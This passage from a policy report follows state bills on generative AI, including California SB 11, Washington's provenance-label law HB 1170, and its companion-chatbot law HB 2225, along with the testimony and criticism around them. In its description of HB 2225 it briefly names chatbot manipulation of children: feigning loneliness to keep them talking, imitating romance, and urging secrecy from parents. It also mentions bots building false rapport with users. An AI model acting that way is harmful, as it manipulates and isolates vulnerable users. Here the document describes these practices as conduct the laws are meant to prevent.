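AB 412 later passed the Assembly but moved slowly. In CalMatters' transcript of a June 8, 2026 hearing, *Senate Standing Committee on Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection* (2026), the chair proposes to begin with the bill. That is its last confirmed step, almost 15 months after Jaisimha testified.

SB 11, the California AI Abuse Act, concerned how people use AI after developers have trained it. Senator Angelique Ashby's bill would have brought AI-generated or manipulated images and videos under existing law on the right of publicity, which lets people control commercial use of their likeness, and on criminal false impersonation. It also called for a warning to users about misuse, and would have required the Judicial Council, which makes rules for California's courts, to study how judges should handle evidence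 that AI may have generated or altered.

Jaisimha testified for the bill before the Assembly Judiciary Committee on June 17, 2025. He said developers have "a duty of care that they're not fulfilling", because their models can produce harmful images only when built and tested without proper care. He cited evidence that consumer warnings change behavior and said the bill's penalties would make developers more careful. He also said existing technology could label a recording offered as court evidence and keep it secure until a judge considered it.

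The argument about penalties is the hardest to follow, because laws on impersonation and publicity rights mainly apply to the person who makes or uses the fake. They would affect a developer only indirectly, unless victims could also sue the company that supplied the tool. Labels can help authenticate recordings made with the right equipment, but most recordings have no label, and that doesn't make them fake.

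The state Senate had passed SB 11 38–0, and the Assembly committee approved it unanimously on the day Jaisimha spoke. The bill's last confirmed step is referral to the Assembly's public safety committee.

Washington's HB 1170, another Shavers bill on labels, had a clearer result. It requires large providers of generative AI to include provenance data, a record of where content came from, in the images, video and audio their systems produce. Jaisimha first testified for it at the January 2025 hearing on HB 1168, arguing that companies including Adobe, Microsoft and OpenAI had already agreed on technical standards that would satisfy it. The Washington State Senate's *Senate Bill Report E2SHB 1170* (2026) shows that he returned with Wimmer for a Senate hearing on February 20, 2026.

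The Washington Technology Industry Association and the Association of Washington Business opposed the labeling bill that day, along with the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group. Critics called it unworkable and objected to the government putting its message inside users' speech. The committee then weakened the version Jaisimha had testified for by dropping a requirement to give the public a detection tool, stating that nobody would have to reveal trade secrets, and capping penalties at $100,000 per provider. Three days after those changes, the technology association and TechNet testified in favor. The bill cleared the legislature in March, 46–3 in the Senate and 55–38 in the House, according to the Washington House of Representatives' *House Bill Report E2SHB 1170* (2026).

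### Companion chatbots

By 2026 much of the Coalition's attention had moved from training data to companion chatbots, which maintain a human-like relationship with their users. After reports of deaths linked to chatbots, lawmakers in at least 27 states introduced bills that year, according to OPB's *Washington lawmakers move forward with guardrails on AI detection, chatbots* (2026). In Washington, Governor Bob Ferguson requested the legislation and made it one of his priorities. Legislators filed matching bills, HB 2225 in the House and SB 5984 in the Senate.

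The final text, the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), requires operators to tell users that a companion chatbot is not human when a conversation starts and at least every three hours after that. Operators must also have a protocol for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to a crisis service, and must publish how many of these referrals they made in the previous year.

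The rules are stricter if the operator knows that a user is under 18 or directs the chatbot at minors. The reminders must then appear at least hourly, and the operator must take reasonable measures to prevent sexual content and manipulative ways of prolonging the relationship. Examples of such manipulation include pretending to be lonely when the child wants to leave, imitating a romance, and encouraging the child to keep things from parents.

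Jaisimha testified in support of HB 2225 in January 2026, according to Pincus's *HB 2225 (AI Companion Chatbots) testimony, followup email, and thoughts on amendments*. Pincus also notes in *SB 5984 (AI Companion Chatbots) testimony* that Jaisimha pointed out some confusion in the text at the Senate hearing on the companion bill. In a letter for the January 21 hearing, CCIA (2026), a technology trade association that had opposed AB 2013, registered its position as "Other" rather than against.

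Jaisimha set out his reasons more fully in Maryland, where he testified by video on March 12 for a different chatbot bill, SB 827. He wrote that companies build bots that mimic people to create a false rapport, and that users can't give informed consent unless they know they are talking to a machine. He considered the ban on selling users' chat inputs without their permission perhaps the most critical part of the bill, since people ask chatbots about their health and money. He also praised its requirement for monthly safety tests. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) reported that the bill followed a model EPIC had written. The Maryland General Assembly's *Committee Testimony and Witness Signup* (2026) lists Chamber of Progress, the Motion Picture Association and the state's retailers among the opponents.

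In the same testimony, Jaisimha wrote that the Coalition had "helped pass" SB 243, a 2025 California chatbot law, and had recently worked on bills in Washington and Oregon. The hearing notes confirm that he took part in Washington, but not that his part was decisive. Pincus thought the bill almost certain to pass because the governor had asked for it. The Senate approved HB 2225 by 43–5 and the House by 74–21. Ferguson signed it on March 24, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Hunton's summary, *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* (2026). SB 5984 was no longer needed and went back to the Senate Rules Committee.

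The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, objected that operators would have to guess what the law required. Its *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026) cites "suggestive dialogue" and "excessive praise", which the bill doesn't define and which courts would have to judge from tone and context. It also argues that the stricter rules for known minors don't specify how to establish a user's age, so a cautious company might collect more personal information from everyone or restrict lawful services. The foundation did consider the reminders and the crisis protocol concrete, and it proposed a defense for operators who had made good-faith efforts to provide them.

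Legislators kept both disputed phrases and did not add the defense. The foundation's objection to "excessive praise" is strong, because a friendly chatbot praises people constantly and the law doesn't define how much is excessive. The objection is weaker for the other listed techniques. For example, it is fairly clear when a chatbot is telling a child not to talk to their parents.

Pincus attacked the bill for doing too little. The ban on manipulation protects only minors, so in Pincus's view it gives companies permission to manipulate adults, including older people and those with mental illness. Pincus's *SB 5984 (AI Companion Chatbots)* reports that researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford made a similar case at a February hearing. The Nexus of Privacy's *2026 Washington state legislature* (2026), Pincus's review of the session, calls the bill a wasted opportunity, says other states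 may copy it, and notes that a California ballot initiative funded by OpenAI had similar language. Legislators did fix one loophole Pincus had found. The original definition covered chatbots that asked unprompted personal questions, so a developer could have avoided it by having the chatbot make leading statements instead.

Similar wording doesn't show that OpenAI shaped the Washington law, which also lets individuals sue, a provision that works against the industry. Jaisimha emphasized the right to sue in March 2026, when Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* examined chatbot bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho. The bills resembled a new Oregon law but limited lawsuits, and all except Georgia's exempted chatbots built into another service, which could cover some run by Meta and Google. Google publicly supported three of the bills. Jaisimha said that leaving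 enforcement to an attorney general is a problem when the office lacks staff and has to ask for money. He had seen the cost of enforcement count against HB 1168 a year earlier.

He also criticized provisions that protect children only when a company knows a user's age, calling them a "technical loophole". Chamber of Progress replied that companies can't verify age without invading privacy. Washington's law has a similar gap. It covers any chatbot directed at minors, but a child using a general-purpose chatbot gets the stricter protections only if the operator knows the child's age. Pincus's proposal to ban manipulation of any user would have closed that gap without age checks.
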